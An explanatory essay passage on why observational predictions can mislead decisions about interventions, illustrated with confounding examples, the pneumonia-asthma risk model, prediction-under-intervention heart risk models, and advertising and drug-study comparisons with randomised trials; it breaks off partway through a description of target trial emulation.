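# Acting on observational predictions as if they forecast the effects of interventions

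## What a prediction says and what an action needs

Predictive models use records of past cases to estimate how likely an outcome is. Hospitals use them to estimate a patient's risk of dying, and lenders use them to estimate the chance that a borrower will default. Here, a predictor is any system that returns the probability of an outcome given stated information, and the operator is the person or organisation that uses this probability to decide what to do. If past cases with some feature x usually had outcome y, the predictor will give y a high probability when x is present. An operator who can bring x about then concludes that doing so will cause y, and it is easy to miss that this is a separate inference. The conclusion may be right, but it may also be wrong about the size of the effect or even its direction. If the direction is wrong, the operator may take a harmful action because the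 prediction made it look beneficial.

The problem is much older than machine learning. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) traces the first mathematical treatment to the geneticist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. Wright drew arrows from causes to effects because an equation linking a disease to its symptom can be rearranged to make the symptom look like the cause. Anyone who acts on the output of a large model now faces the same problem. It also bears on proposals such as Scientist AI, a predictor that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at the research organisation LawZero want to build around a causal model of the world.

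Ordinary research prose makes this mistake easier. "Early skills predict later achievement" describes which pupils do well, but a school board can easily read it as advice to teach the skills earlier. According to *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, a study of how people read such wording, causally ambiguous language can make research seem better and more relevant to policy.

### Seeing and doing

An observational prediction, written P(y | x), is the probability of y among cases where x turns out to hold. An analyst can estimate it from the proportion of recorded cases with x that also have y. An interventional prediction, written P(y | do(x)), is the probability of y if someone makes x hold, whatever would otherwise have determined x. In the textbook chapter *The Effects of Interventions*, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) illustrate the difference with ice cream sales and violent crime, which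 both rise in hot weather. Police could therefore use ice cream sales to predict violent crime, but closing every ice cream shop in the city would not change the crime rate.

The do-notation has an exact meaning in a structural causal model, which is a set of equations relating each variable to its causes and to chance. Here sales and crime both depend on temperature. The intervention do(sales = 0) replaces the equation for sales with the constant zero and leaves the other equations unchanged. Conditioning on low sales leaves all the equations in place and selects the days when sales happened to be low, which were mostly cold days.

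A causal effect is the difference between the outcomes expected under two actions for the same population. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024), an epidemiology textbook, compares everyone receiving a treatment with no one receiving it. The effect is an average, so it can hide differences between individuals. In the book's example, a family of twenty Greek gods, ten would die if all received a heart transplant and ten would die if none did. The average effect is zero, even though the transplant would kill six of them and save six others.

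In the ice cream case, temperature is a confounder, a factor that influences both the action and the outcome and so creates an association that is not the action's effect. An association can also come from reverse causation, where the supposed outcome produces the supposed cause. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell mention a Canadian study that found a correlation between heavy texting and "shallowness" in teenagers. Newspapers took it as proof that texting makes teenagers shallow, but shallow teenagers may like texting more. *Everything Is Prediction* points out that a variable can be highly predictive because it is a consequence of the outcome, and including it then improves predictive accuracy while invalidating any causal interpretation.

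Selection can also create an association between two variables, when a case enters the records only if it passes a filter that depends on both. In Pearl's example, someone tosses two coins many times and records only the tosses that show at least one tail. In those records, the second coin is always tails when the first is heads, but only half the time when the first is tails. Neither coin influences the other, and the association comes entirely from the filter.

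### A thousand patients

Suppose a hospital has records on 1,000 patients with the same disease, 500 severe cases and 500 mild. Doctors treated 400 of the severe patients and 100 of the mild ones. The death rate for severe patients is 50% without the treatment and 30% with it. For mild patients, the rates are 10% and 5%. Severity is the only thing that influenced both the doctors' choice of whom to treat and the patients' chances of survival.

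| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 125 (25%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

An operator who sees only the bottom row finds that 25% of treated patients died, against 18% of the untreated, and may well decide to stop the treatment. If the hospital treated all thousand people, 150 severe and 25 mild patients would die, or 17.5%. If it treated none of them, 250 severe and 50 mild patients would die, or 30%. The treatment therefore reduces mortality by 12.5 percentage points, even though the observed death rate is 7 points higher among treated patients.

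Of the 500 patients who got the treatment, half of the 400 severe patients and a tenth of the 100 mild ones would have died without it, which is 210 deaths, or 42%. The treatment lowered that rate by 17 points, to 25%. But only 18% of the untreated group died, because most of them were mild cases. Without treatment, the treated group's death rate would have been 24 points higher than the untreated group's. The treatment removed 17 of those points, so the treated group's death rate was still 7 points higher.

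Suppose the operator consults a predictor based on the records, and its only input is whether a patient received the treatment. It predicts a 25% risk of death for treated patients and 18% for untreated ones. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) defines a predictor as perfectly calibrated if, among the cases to which it assigns a probability v, the outcome occurs in exactly the fraction v. This predictor meets that definition, because exactly 25% of the treated patients and 18% of the untreated patients die. An auditor who checked it against a million more patients from the same hospital would find no fault in it, as long as the doctors kept choosing whom to treat as before. The operator's mistake is to treat these correct predictions of how often patients in each group die as evidence of what the treatment does.

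Many predictors in use do not include treatment as an input. One that took only severity would return 34% for severe patients (170 deaths among 500) and 9% for mild ones, again with perfect calibration. The 34% is a blend of the 30% risk with treatment and the 50% baseline risk, meaning the probability of a bad outcome if no new action is taken. The doctors' past treatment habits set the proportions. *From algorithms to action*, a paper on prediction models in cancer care, describes such a model as predicting what will happen if doctors keep making the treatment decisions they always made. If an operator uses the model to change those decisions, its predictions may no longer be accurate.

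The same prognosis can therefore support opposite actions. In *2-Step Agent*, Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues (2026) imagine a clinician who learns from a model that a cancer patient has two months to live. If the patients in the training data had received minimal treatment, heavy treatment might extend this patient's life. Palliative care is the kinder course if they had already received the heaviest treatment available. In simulations with simple linear models, Nyberg and colleagues also showed that a single mistaken belief held by the clinician could make outcomes worse than with no model, even though the clinician reasoned perfectly from that belief and the model had the right form for its data.

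### Randomisation and adjustment

If the hospital had assigned the treatment by coin toss, each group would have had about 250 severe and 250 mild patients. About 17.5% of the treated patients and 30% of the untreated would have died, the same rates as if the hospital had treated everyone or no one. A coin toss cuts the link from severity to treatment, as do(x) does in the equations. It also cuts the links from all other factors to treatment, including those nobody thought to measure, so the observational and interventional predictions agree apart from chance differences between the groups. In practice, participants in randomized trials may drop out or fail to take the drug, and for many questions nobody can run a trial at all.

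Without a trial, the analyst can sometimes compute the interventional prediction from ordinary records. The adjustment formula is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

where z runs over the values of the confounder. In words: take the rate of y among cases with x at each level of z, then average those rates using the share of each level in the whole population. For the thousand patients this gives 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.175 with treatment and 0.50 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.30 without. The misleading figure of 25% came from exactly the same death rates under different weights, because 80% of the treated patients were severe: 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.25.

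Pearl, Glymour and Jewell derive the formula from two things that an intervention doesn't change. Treating everyone doesn't change how many patients are severely ill, so P(z) stays the same. It also doesn't change how a patient of a given severity responds, so P(y | x, z) stays the same. The intervention changes only the rule that decided who got the treatment, and the formula leaves that rule out.

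It holds only under certain assumptions, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) sets out for organisations that make decisions with predictive models. The most demanding is unconfoundedness, which requires that among patients of equal recorded severity, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. A judge violates this assumption by relying partly on a defendant's demeanour, which no database records. Overlap requires that both actions have some chance of occurring at every level of z. If the doctors had treated all 500 severe patients, the records would contain no untreated severe patients to support the 50% in the calculation. One person's treatment must also not affect other people's outcomes, an assumption that is doubtful for a vaccine or a scarce hospital bed. Finally, the action in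 the records must be the one the operator will take. Hernán and Robins observe that transplants by a skilled surgeon and a poor one may share a name in the database but have different effects.

Adding more variables to z is not a safe substitute for thinking about these conditions. Suppose a drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, and the records hold each patient's blood pressure at the end of the study. Comparing treated and untreated patients with equal final readings leaves out part of the drug's effect. Pearl's back-door criterion, a test for causal diagrams, excludes such variables. It permits adjustment for a set of factors if none of them is a consequence of the action and together they block every path between action and outcome that begins with an arrow into the action. Applying it requires a diagram of what causes what, which the records do not contain.

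The adjusted figures depend on that diagram, and a different account of the same thousand patients shows how much. Suppose the treatment does nothing, and at each level of severity the doctors withheld it from the frailest patients but nobody recorded frailty. With or without treatment, 30% of the 400 severe patients who received it would have died, as would 50% of the 100 severe patients who didn't. In the mild groups, the rates would have been 5% for the treated patients and 10% for the untreated. The table would be the same, and the adjustment formula would still give death rates of 17.5% with treatment and 30% without. But the true rate would be 21.5% whether the hospital treated everyone or no one.

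A causal effect is identifiable when the available data and stated assumptions determine it. By Pearl's definition, any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same data must also agree on the effect. The useful-treatment and hidden-frailty stories produce the same data but disagree on the effect, so the table alone does not identify it. Assuming that severity is the only confounder rules out the frailty story, which a larger sample could not do. Pearl notes that the influence of an ordinary Bayesian prior tends to fade as data accumulate, whereas the influence of a causal assumption remains substantial however large the sample grows. A predictor given severity and treatment would report 30%, 50%, 5% and 10%, but no test of its accuracy on these records can show whether acting would produce the same rates.

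### When a prediction is enough

Observational predictions can still be useful for decisions. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) argue that economists were so focused on causal questions that they overlooked a large class of decisions that need only a forecast. They contrast a policymaker who faces a drought and considers paying for a rain dance with one who sees clouds and considers taking an umbrella. The first needs to know whether the dance causes rain, while the second needs to know only how likely rain is, because taking an umbrella doesn't affect the rain.

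Their formal version splits the value of an action into two parts. Let π be the payoff, which depends on the action x and the outcome y. Then

dπ/dx = ∂π/∂x + (∂π/∂y)(∂y/∂x)

The term ∂π/∂x is the value of the action with the outcome held fixed. Evaluating it requires a prediction of y because this value can depend on the outcome, as an umbrella is more useful in the rain. The remaining product, (∂π/∂y)(∂y/∂x), is the value the action adds by changing the outcome, and evaluating it requires a causal effect. An umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains, so ∂y/∂x is zero and so is the product. A rain dance is of no use in itself, so ∂π/∂x is zero and the dance's value depends entirely on its effect on rain.

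An observational prediction is therefore enough when the action does not affect the predicted event and the operator already knows what the action is worth if the event happens and if it does not. The forecast must not affect the event either, a condition that credit scores can fail. Gopalan and Hu assign a loss of 0.1 to carrying the umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 to getting caught in the rain without it. If the probability of rain is p, the expected loss is 0.1 × (1 − p) for carrying it and 0.9 × p for leaving it at home, so one should carry it whenever p is at least 0.1. Someone who has only the forecast can apply that rule safely if the forecast is calibrated, although calibration did not help in choosing a treatment.

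Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so a patient who dies within the year gains little from it. The decision depends on how long the patient will live, and the operation hardly changes that once the patient has survived it. To keep the problem one of prediction, they left out deaths in the first month, some of which the surgery may have caused. Of 98,090 patients who had the operation in 2010, 4.2% died in the eleven months after the first. Among the tenth their model ranked most at risk, about 24% died. In their simulation, giving those operations to eligible patients at medium risk instead would avoid about 10,500 futile procedures a year.

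Even here, the payoff depends on a causal assumption. If the patients closest to death were also those whom a new hip would relieve most, refusing them surgery would be a harder choice than it appears from the mortality figures alone. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked indirect signs of need, such as physiotherapy and doctor visits for joint pain, and found that they did not vary significantly with predicted risk. This is reassuring, but it does not measure how much patients would benefit from surgery.

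The boundary is less clear in some of their other examples. They class a judge's decision to detain or release a defendant before trial as a prediction problem, since it depends on the chance that the defendant will commit a crime. Yet detention affects that chance. The judge needs to know only the risk on release because the effect of detention is obvious enough to assume, since a person in jail has little opportunity to reoffend outside it. Liu and colleagues note that American courts also use the same risk scores to assign supervised release, which can mean anything from an electronic tag to sessions with a counsellor. The evidence on how supervised release affects reoffending is mixed, and close surveillance can itself lead to violations. A judge who assigns it to the defendants with the highest scores is assuming that it works on them, but the scores contain no information about whether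 it does.

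## Pneumonia patients whose low risk came from treatment

Doctors have to decide whether to admit a patient with pneumonia to hospital or send them home with antibiotics. In the United States in the 1990s, hospital treatment cost at least 18 times as much as treatment at home, and roughly nine in ten admitted patients survived. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to predict which patients doctors could safely treat at home. Some of their models predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, apparently because hospitals had treated them more intensively.

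### The records and the models

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues used the records of 14,199 adults whose stays at 78 American hospitals ended between July 1987 and December 1988. About 11% had died. Each record held 46 facts about the patient, including age, asthma, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. They built eight models from 9,847 of the records and tested them on the other 4,352. One was logistic regression, a standard method in medical research, which adds up a weight for each feature of the patient and converts the total into a probability. Another was a neural network with about 600 weights, which a doctor could not easily inspect. A third program produced if-then rules, such as one predicting survival for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen was above a certain level.

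The test matched the intended use. The researchers used each model to select the patients it rated most likely to survive, then counted how many of them had died. When they selected about 30% of patients, fewer than 1.5% of those selected had died, whichever model they used. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) reports that the project's clinicians wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients labelled low risk. One set of rules achieved this. It labelled 1,521 of the test patients low risk, and 15 of them had died.

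Neither paper mentions a rule about asthma. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) described one twenty years later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Caruana had worked on the original project. They write that the rule gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death than pneumonia patients in general. They explain that hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than the average patient.

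The neural networks were the most accurate models, which made them the leading candidates for a clinical trial. The team decided against them, reasoning that if the rules had learned the asthma pattern, the networks must have learned it too. The team could have corrected for asthma but had no way of finding out what else needed correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and following a network's predictions would then mean sending them home as well. The team preferred logistic regression. Its weight for asthma was also negative, but anyone could see that weight and change it.

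Caruana and colleagues use the AUC to illustrate how much accuracy was lost by choosing a readable model. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than to one who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. They cite 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset, but a gap of only about 0.02 on the 14,199 patients. The larger gap comes from *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), and it probably overstates the loss. Cooper's team got 0.83 from logistic regression when they trained it on 1,200 patients but 0.77 when they used all 1,601, possibly because of how they selected its variables. The if-then rules scored 0.85, which was not significantly worse than the network.

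### From "low risk" to "safe to send home"

Under the intended decision rule, which Caruana (2017) described in a talk, low-risk patients would take antibiotics at home and call if they did not feel better, while high-risk patients would go into hospital. Suppose a woman with asthma arrives with pneumonia, and the model predicts a low risk of death. This is correct as a description of similar patients in the records, few of whom died. The operator takes it to mean that her illness is not very dangerous and sends her home. But if the intensive-care explanation is right, aggressive hospital treatment kept the death rate among those patients low. Her risk is then low only if she gets the same treatment, which the operator has withheld because of the prediction.

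A patient can have a low predicted risk because the illness is mild or because the treatment works. For example, using invented numbers, a healthy 25-year-old man and the woman with asthma might both have a predicted risk of 3%. If they were sent home, his risk might still be 3%, but hers might be 20%. The model cannot learn this difference because everyone in the data was in hospital, so the records lack the overlap that the adjustment formula requires.

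Cooper and colleagues wrote in 1997 that using the models required assuming that a patient with a very low probability of dying in hospital would also have a very low probability of dying at home. Ambrosino and colleagues said the same about their rules and planned to check the assumption on data that included outpatients. The assumption is reasonable for most young patients with normal test results, but it fails for patients whose low risk depends on being in hospital, and the predicted probability does not show which patients those are.

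The 2005 study included outpatients as well as inpatients, with 2,287 patients at five institutions. Cooper and colleagues used the patients' data to predict "dire outcomes", meaning death within 30 days, a severe complication or admission to intensive care for certain emergencies. Of 686 test patients, the neural network would have sent 394 home, and five of those had a dire outcome. Doctors had treated 280 at home, also with five dire outcomes. From this, the researchers estimated that the network could save American hospitals $1.479 billion a year without harming patients. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, and the estimate assumes that they would all have fared the same at home.

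Cooper and colleagues defended the assumption by noting that the network recommended home treatment only for patients at very low risk and took many of their characteristics into account. Neither point addresses patients whose risk is very low because of hospital care. They also cited a controlled trial with 1,743 patients, in which giving doctors the output of a mortality model reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients' wellbeing. This is better evidence because it measures what happened when doctors acted on predictions. But the trial tested a different model, and its average result could be good even if a small group, such as people with asthma, was harmed.

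Good practice in prediction helped to hide the effect of treatment. Cooper and colleagues did not use length of stay or intensive care as inputs, because nobody knows these when a patient arrives. They used them, along with whether the patient was treated at home or in hospital, only as extra quantities for the network to predict during training. This is correct for a forecast, but a model meant to guide the choice between home and hospital has to give a separate risk for each. In 1997 the team had said it planned to build models that predicted outcomes separately for inpatients and outpatients.

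### How far anyone tested the explanation

The intensive-care explanation is plausible, but Caruana and colleagues report no test of it. They do not say how many asthma patients went to intensive care, or compare those who did with those who did not. They also state, without data, that people with asthma would be at much higher risk outside hospital. Both claims seem to rest on what doctors knew about asthma and how hospitals treat it.

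Other explanations would fit the same pattern. Doctors may admit people with asthma at a lower threshold, so that those admitted have milder pneumonia than other admitted patients. Asthma would then look protective in records that contain only admitted patients, even if intensive care made no difference. This would be the same kind of selection as in Pearl's two-coin example. People with asthma might also seek help sooner when they have trouble breathing. Record-keeping could contribute too, because the database used the same code for "no asthma" and for charts that did not mention asthma. If staff were less likely to record asthma in patients who arrived close to death, asthma would appear safer than it is.

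If intensive care explains the low risk among patients with asthma, sending them home could kill some of them. If hospitals instead admit people with asthma when their pneumonia is milder, the low risk comes from those mild cases, and the model will underestimate the danger for a patient with asthma and severe pneumonia even if the hospital admits her. None of the explanations makes the low prediction a good reason to send her home, so the team's caution was justified. But a doctor who knows that the prediction is unsafe to use this way still doesn't know how dangerous home treatment would be. The 2005 data could hardly have settled that, because there were only five dire outcomes among the 280 test patients treated at home.

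### What a readable model shows

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a type of model that is both accurate and easy to inspect. It has the form

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Each fⱼ is a curve showing how much one feature adds to or subtracts from the risk score, and the last sum covers a few pairs of features, such as age and cancer. A doctor can look at every curve. The model's AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, and it again predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, and said they would remove or edit the terms if further investigation confirmed this.

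Editing the asthma term stops the model from recommending home treatment because of asthma, but it does not produce the right risk. Setting the term to zero gives the woman the same prediction as a patient without asthma whose other findings match hers. That is still a risk under hospital care, and it is too low if she would be in more danger at home than the other patient. An editor could instead redraw the term so that asthma raises the risk, but the hospital records do not show by how much. Removing asthma from the data and refitting the model may not remove the pattern, because wheezing and chronic lung disease are also among the 46 variables and could take over part of asthma's role. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves describe correlations, and that adding or removing features would change the other features' curves.

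Readers are also likely to notice only patterns that surprise them. The asthma rule stood out because doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Suppose some other condition carries a 30% risk of death without treatment, and hospitals reduce this to 15%. The model's curve for that condition would still rise, as doctors would expect, so nobody would think to edit it. But the predicted risk would be half what the patient would face without that treatment.

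### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

A doctor choosing between treatments needs a separate prediction for each. Methods for prediction under intervention aim to provide this by estimating P(y | do(a), x), the probability of the outcome for a patient with characteristics x if doctors follow treatment plan a. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) develops such methods for use in preventing heart disease and stroke, using the records of four million British patients.

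Adding treatment as an input to an ordinary model is usually not enough. Sperrin and colleagues note that the coefficient on blood-pressure drugs commonly has the opposite sign to the drugs' effect. As with the thousand patients, the people who get the treatment tend to be at higher risk, often for reasons that the other variables do not fully capture. Their example is Jane, a hypothetical 65-year-old with diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. An ordinary model puts her ten-year risk at 15.32% without the drugs and 17.68% with them. These protective drugs look dangerous even though the model includes them, whereas among the pneumonia patients an unrecorded treatment seems to have made a dangerous condition look protective.

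One solution is to fix the drugs' coefficient at the effect found in randomised trials and estimate the rest of the model from the records. Jane's predicted risk is then 17.25% without the drugs and 12.79% with them. But if the drugs have brought her blood pressure down to 120 by her next appointment, the model counts their effect twice. It lowers her predicted risk once because she takes them and again because her blood pressure is lower, even though lowering blood pressure is how the drugs work. The prediction becomes 11.05% instead of 12.79%. Sperrin and colleagues can prevent this double counting by continuing to enter her blood pressure from before treatment, but that becomes impractical when several treatments affect several risk factors.

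The third version therefore represents treatments by what they change. It fixes the effects of blood pressure, cholesterol and body mass index on risk at values derived from published studies. A drug or a diet then changes Jane's risk by changing those three numbers. This version can compare treatments that aren't in the records, such as a new exercise programme, but it assumes that a ten-point fall in blood pressure lowers risk by the same amount whether it comes from a drug or from exercise.

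The added flexibility made the predictions somewhat less accurate. An ordinary model uses whatever coefficients best fit the records, and high blood pressure may help to predict heart disease partly because it often occurs alongside other problems. Fixing its coefficient at the causal value discards that information. The average gap between predicted and observed risk rose from 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points, and for a tenth of patients it was at least 1.4 points. Sperrin and colleagues also assumed no further benefit from lowering blood pressure below 120, with similar limits for cholesterol and body mass index, and they say this contributed to the worse fit.

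### The two-component model

Their final design separates the two jobs. The first component is a mostly ordinary predictor, which estimates a patient's risk at the first visit if current treatment continues. It can use anything that improves the forecast, including whether the patient already takes blood-pressure drugs, because nobody will read that coefficient as the drugs' effect. The second component contains the causal effects from outside studies and applies them only to changes after the first visit:

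log hazard = b(patient at first visit) + i(changes since first visit)

The hazard is the rate at which people who are still free of heart disease and stroke develop them. For Jane, the first component gives a ten-year risk of 16.88%. The second uses an estimate that each extra point of blood pressure multiplies the hazard by 1.025. Lowering her pressure by 20 points therefore reduces the hazard to 1/1.025²⁰, or about 61%, of what it was. Her ten-year risk becomes 1 − (1 − 0.1688)^0.61, or about 10.7%. At later visits, the first component keeps her original blood pressure and updates only things that treatment can't change, such as her age, so that no benefit is counted twice.

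| Model | Jane's risk without the drugs | With the drugs | Average gap between predicted and observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary predictor | 15.32% | 17.68% | 0.1 points |
| Drug effect fixed from trials | 17.25% | 12.79% | 0.1 points |
| Risk-factor effects fixed from studies | 18.71% | 11.95% | 0.5 points |
| Two-component model | 16.88% | 10.74% | 0.1 points |

The last two rows assume that the drugs lower Jane's blood pressure to 120. The two-component model recovers the accuracy the third version lost, but the final column gives little information about whether the drugs would reduce her risk by six points. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment, so Sperrin and colleagues adjusted the outcomes in their test data using the same drug effects they had put into the models. They say their results assume those effects are correct.

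They also tried a check that did not depend on the imported effects. It used only patients who kept to a given treatment plan, weighted to represent all patients. The two-component model looked badly calibrated on this check. But the same method gave reversed estimates of the treatments' effects, which suggests that confounding had distorted the check as well. The check therefore neither confirms nor refutes the model, and Sperrin and colleagues say that evaluating such models without circularity remains difficult.

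Many randomised trials have measured the effects of blood-pressure drugs. For pneumonia, a two-component model could estimate the risk of the woman with asthma under the usual hospital care, but it would still need an estimate of how much that risk would rise if she went home. Cooper and colleagues considered randomly assigning pneumonia patients to home or hospital, but rejected this as unethical because some severely ill patients would have to stay at home. They suggested randomising the doctors instead, so that only some could consult the model. Such a trial could show whether using the model helps patients overall, but it would measure the danger to people with asthma only if enough of them took part and the model changed where their doctors treated them.

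## Advertising and drug studies checked against randomised trials

A randomised trial could have shown whether the thousand patients' treatment worked, but their records alone could not. When researchers have both a trial and ordinary records of the same action, they can estimate its effect from the records alone and compare the estimate with the trial's result. Economists have done this for online advertising and epidemiologists for prescription drugs. The advertising estimates were badly wrong, even when analysts knew thousands of facts about each person. The drug estimates were often close, especially when researchers could copy the trial's design.

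### eBay's search adverts

Search engines show adverts above their ordinary results and charge the advertiser for each click. People who click an eBay advert often buy something afterwards, so the adverts seem to pay for themselves many times over. But a person who searches for a second-hand guitar usually wants one already, and without the advert might have clicked eBay's unpaid link further down the page and bought the same guitar. The wish to buy is a confounder because it leads to both the click and the purchase.

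Sales figures for whole regions have the same flaw. eBay pays for each click, so when more people in a region are shopping, its spending rises automatically along with its sales. An analyst who relates sales to spending will credit the adverts with purchases that came from the extra demand.

Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, describe how eBay tested its search adverts by switching them off. The first test, in 2012, covered searches that included the word "eBay". The company stopped buying adverts for these searches on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine, but kept buying them on Google as a comparison. Almost all the visitors who would have clicked on the adverts came through the unpaid link instead, and the adverts had no measurable short-term benefit.

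For other keywords, eBay used a Google setting that let it choose where its adverts appeared. It picked regions at random, covering about 30% of its American traffic, and stopped the adverts there for 60 days. Blake and colleagues then compared the change in sales in those regions with the change elsewhere.

A regression on the records alone, which allowed for differences between regions and dates, estimated the return on this spending at more than 1,600%, or over $17 back for each dollar. The experiment estimated it at −63%, or about 37 cents back. An operator who trusted the regression would have raised the budget for adverts that were losing money.

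The adverts brought in sales from people who were new to eBay or seldom used it, but most of the money went on adverts shown to frequent customers who would have bought anyway. The experiments measured only short-term sales. A little-known shop that appears far down the unpaid results might gain much more from the same kind of advert.

### Five thousand facts about each Facebook user

eBay's regression included no measure of how much each person wanted to buy. One obvious remedy is to record more about people and adjust for it. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested this remedy with data that few advertisers could ever obtain. They took 563 American advertising experiments that started on Facebook between November 2019 and March 2020. Some experiments tested several versions of a campaign, so there were 663 pairs of test and control groups, with 1,673 measured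 outcomes.

In these experiments, Facebook randomly splits an advertiser's target audience into a test group and a control group. Every time someone loads a page, advertisers compete in an automatic auction for the space on it. If the advert being tested wins the auction, a person in the test group may see it, but Facebook shows a person in the control group the runner-up's advert instead.

Typically, about 77% of the test group saw the advert during the campaign. To imitate an advertiser who had not run a trial, Gordon and colleagues set the control group aside and compared people in the test group who saw the advert with those who did not. People who saw the advert differed in many ways from those who did not. They had to visit Facebook to see it, and frequent visitors also tend to be more active elsewhere online, including in shops. The auction adds to these differences because it favours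 adverts that Facebook expects the person to act on.

The researchers had over 5,000 features to correct for this, including users' ages, interests, numbers of friends and recent clicks, and whether they had bought from the advertiser in the previous month. They also had Facebook's own estimate of how likely each person was to respond, which helps decide the auction.

The researchers tried two methods of adjustment. In the first, a neural network estimated each user's propensity score, the probability that someone with that user's features would see the advert. They sorted users into 100 bands by this score, compared those who saw the advert with those who did not within each band, and averaged the differences. This works like the adjustment formula, with the score used in place of thousands of separate confounders.

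The second method, double machine learning, adds a network that predicts whether each user will buy. The method then compares the errors in the two predictions. If people who saw the advert more often than predicted also bought more often than predicted, the analyst attributes the extra purchases to the advert. Each user's predictions come from networks trained on other users, so the networks can't have memorised what that user did.

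Gordon and colleagues report the results as lift, the percentage by which an advert raised purchases, or another action, among the people who saw it. If those people would have made 100 purchases without the advert and made 105 with it, the lift is 5%. The table shows the median lift across campaigns.

| Outcome | Randomised trial | Propensity score | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 173% | 83% |
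| Middle steps, such as adding an item to the basket | 18% | 176% | 58% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 64% | 24% |

Errors of this size can reverse a decision. Suppose a campaign cost $20,000 and the people who saw it made 10,500 purchases, each worth $20 in profit before advertising costs. If the true lift is 5%, the adverts caused 500 purchases and earned $10,000, half of what the campaign cost. An analyst who estimated a lift of 24% would credit the adverts with about 2,030 purchases and more than $40,000, twice what the campaign cost.

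The double machine learning estimate differed significantly from the trial's for 75% of the 1,673 outcomes, and the propensity-score estimate did for 89%. With millions of users in each experiment, even a small error can be statistically significant, so these percentages alone would not show that the methods are unreliable. The gaps between the medians are a more serious problem.

### What the user data left out

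Gordon and colleagues think the fault lay mostly in the data. A person saw the advert only if they were online when the advertiser was bidding, the advert won the auction, and they scrolled far enough to reach it. To correct for this selection, an analyst would need to know the state of each auction, including the competing bids. Facebook runs billions of auctions a day and does not normally keep all of this information. The researchers doubt that any platform could justify the cost of storing it, since running a trial is usually cheaper.

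The timing of the data may have mattered too. The researchers recorded most user characteristics on the Sunday before a campaign began, but a typical campaign lasted 30 days. Someone who started planning a holiday in the second week would spend more time online, see more travel adverts and perhaps book a flight. Characteristics recorded before the campaign would not show this new interest in travel.

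The adjustment also needs overlap, which here means that some people must miss the advert by chance. Gordon and colleagues give the example of a user hiking in the backcountry who rarely has a connection. But that person can't easily shop online either, so the trip would affect both exposure and purchases. Missing an advert because the advertiser's budget ran out that day is closer to the kind of chance the method requires.

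Both methods did better for campaigns aimed at a broad audience than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. They also did better when a larger share of the test group had not seen the advert, which gave the researchers more people to compare with. Advertisers who run experiments may differ from those who don't, so the typical error could be larger or smaller elsewhere, but other advertisers would have much less information about each user.

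*Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, first released in 2023 and revised in April 2026, uses 2,226 Meta experiments to learn which features of a campaign go with a large effect. It proposes using those features to predict the effects of campaigns that had no experiment. Among campaigns held back for testing, the predictions accounted for 88% of the variation in extra purchases or other actions per dollar, compared with 19% for the usual industry measure, which credits an advert with any purchase made within seven days of a last click.

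One useful input is the number of purchases credited to clicks. The back-door criterion would rule out adjusting for this number because it is partly a result of the advertising. It can be used here because it only helps to forecast a campaign's effect, which the trials have already measured correctly for the campaigns used in training. But the approach assumes that campaigns without a trial resemble those with one. If advertisers run trials mainly on campaigns they already think are good, the forecasts for the rest could be too high.

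### Re-creating drug trials from insurance claims

Drug researchers often use target trial emulation, in which they describe the randomised trial that would answer their question, then imitate each part of it as closely as they can with existing records. In the RCT-DUPLICATE project, researchers emulated 32 real trials using claims from three US health insurance databases, so that they could check their answers against the trials' results. Wang and Schneeweiss (2023) report the findings in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*.

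One of the emulated trials, CAROLINA, compared the rates of heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death in patients taking one of two diabetes drugs, linagliptin or glimepiride.

1. The researchers set out the trial's protocol: which patients could join, which drugs they took, which outcomes counted and how long follow-up lasted.
2. They looked for the nearest equivalent of each item in the claims, which list diagnoses, procedures and dispensed drugs. The claims do not give a cause of death, so the researchers counted deaths from any cause.
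3. They selected patients who were just starting one of the two drugs, and began follow-up from that point. Long-term users would have been a filtered group, because patients who had died or suffered side effects would already have dropped out.
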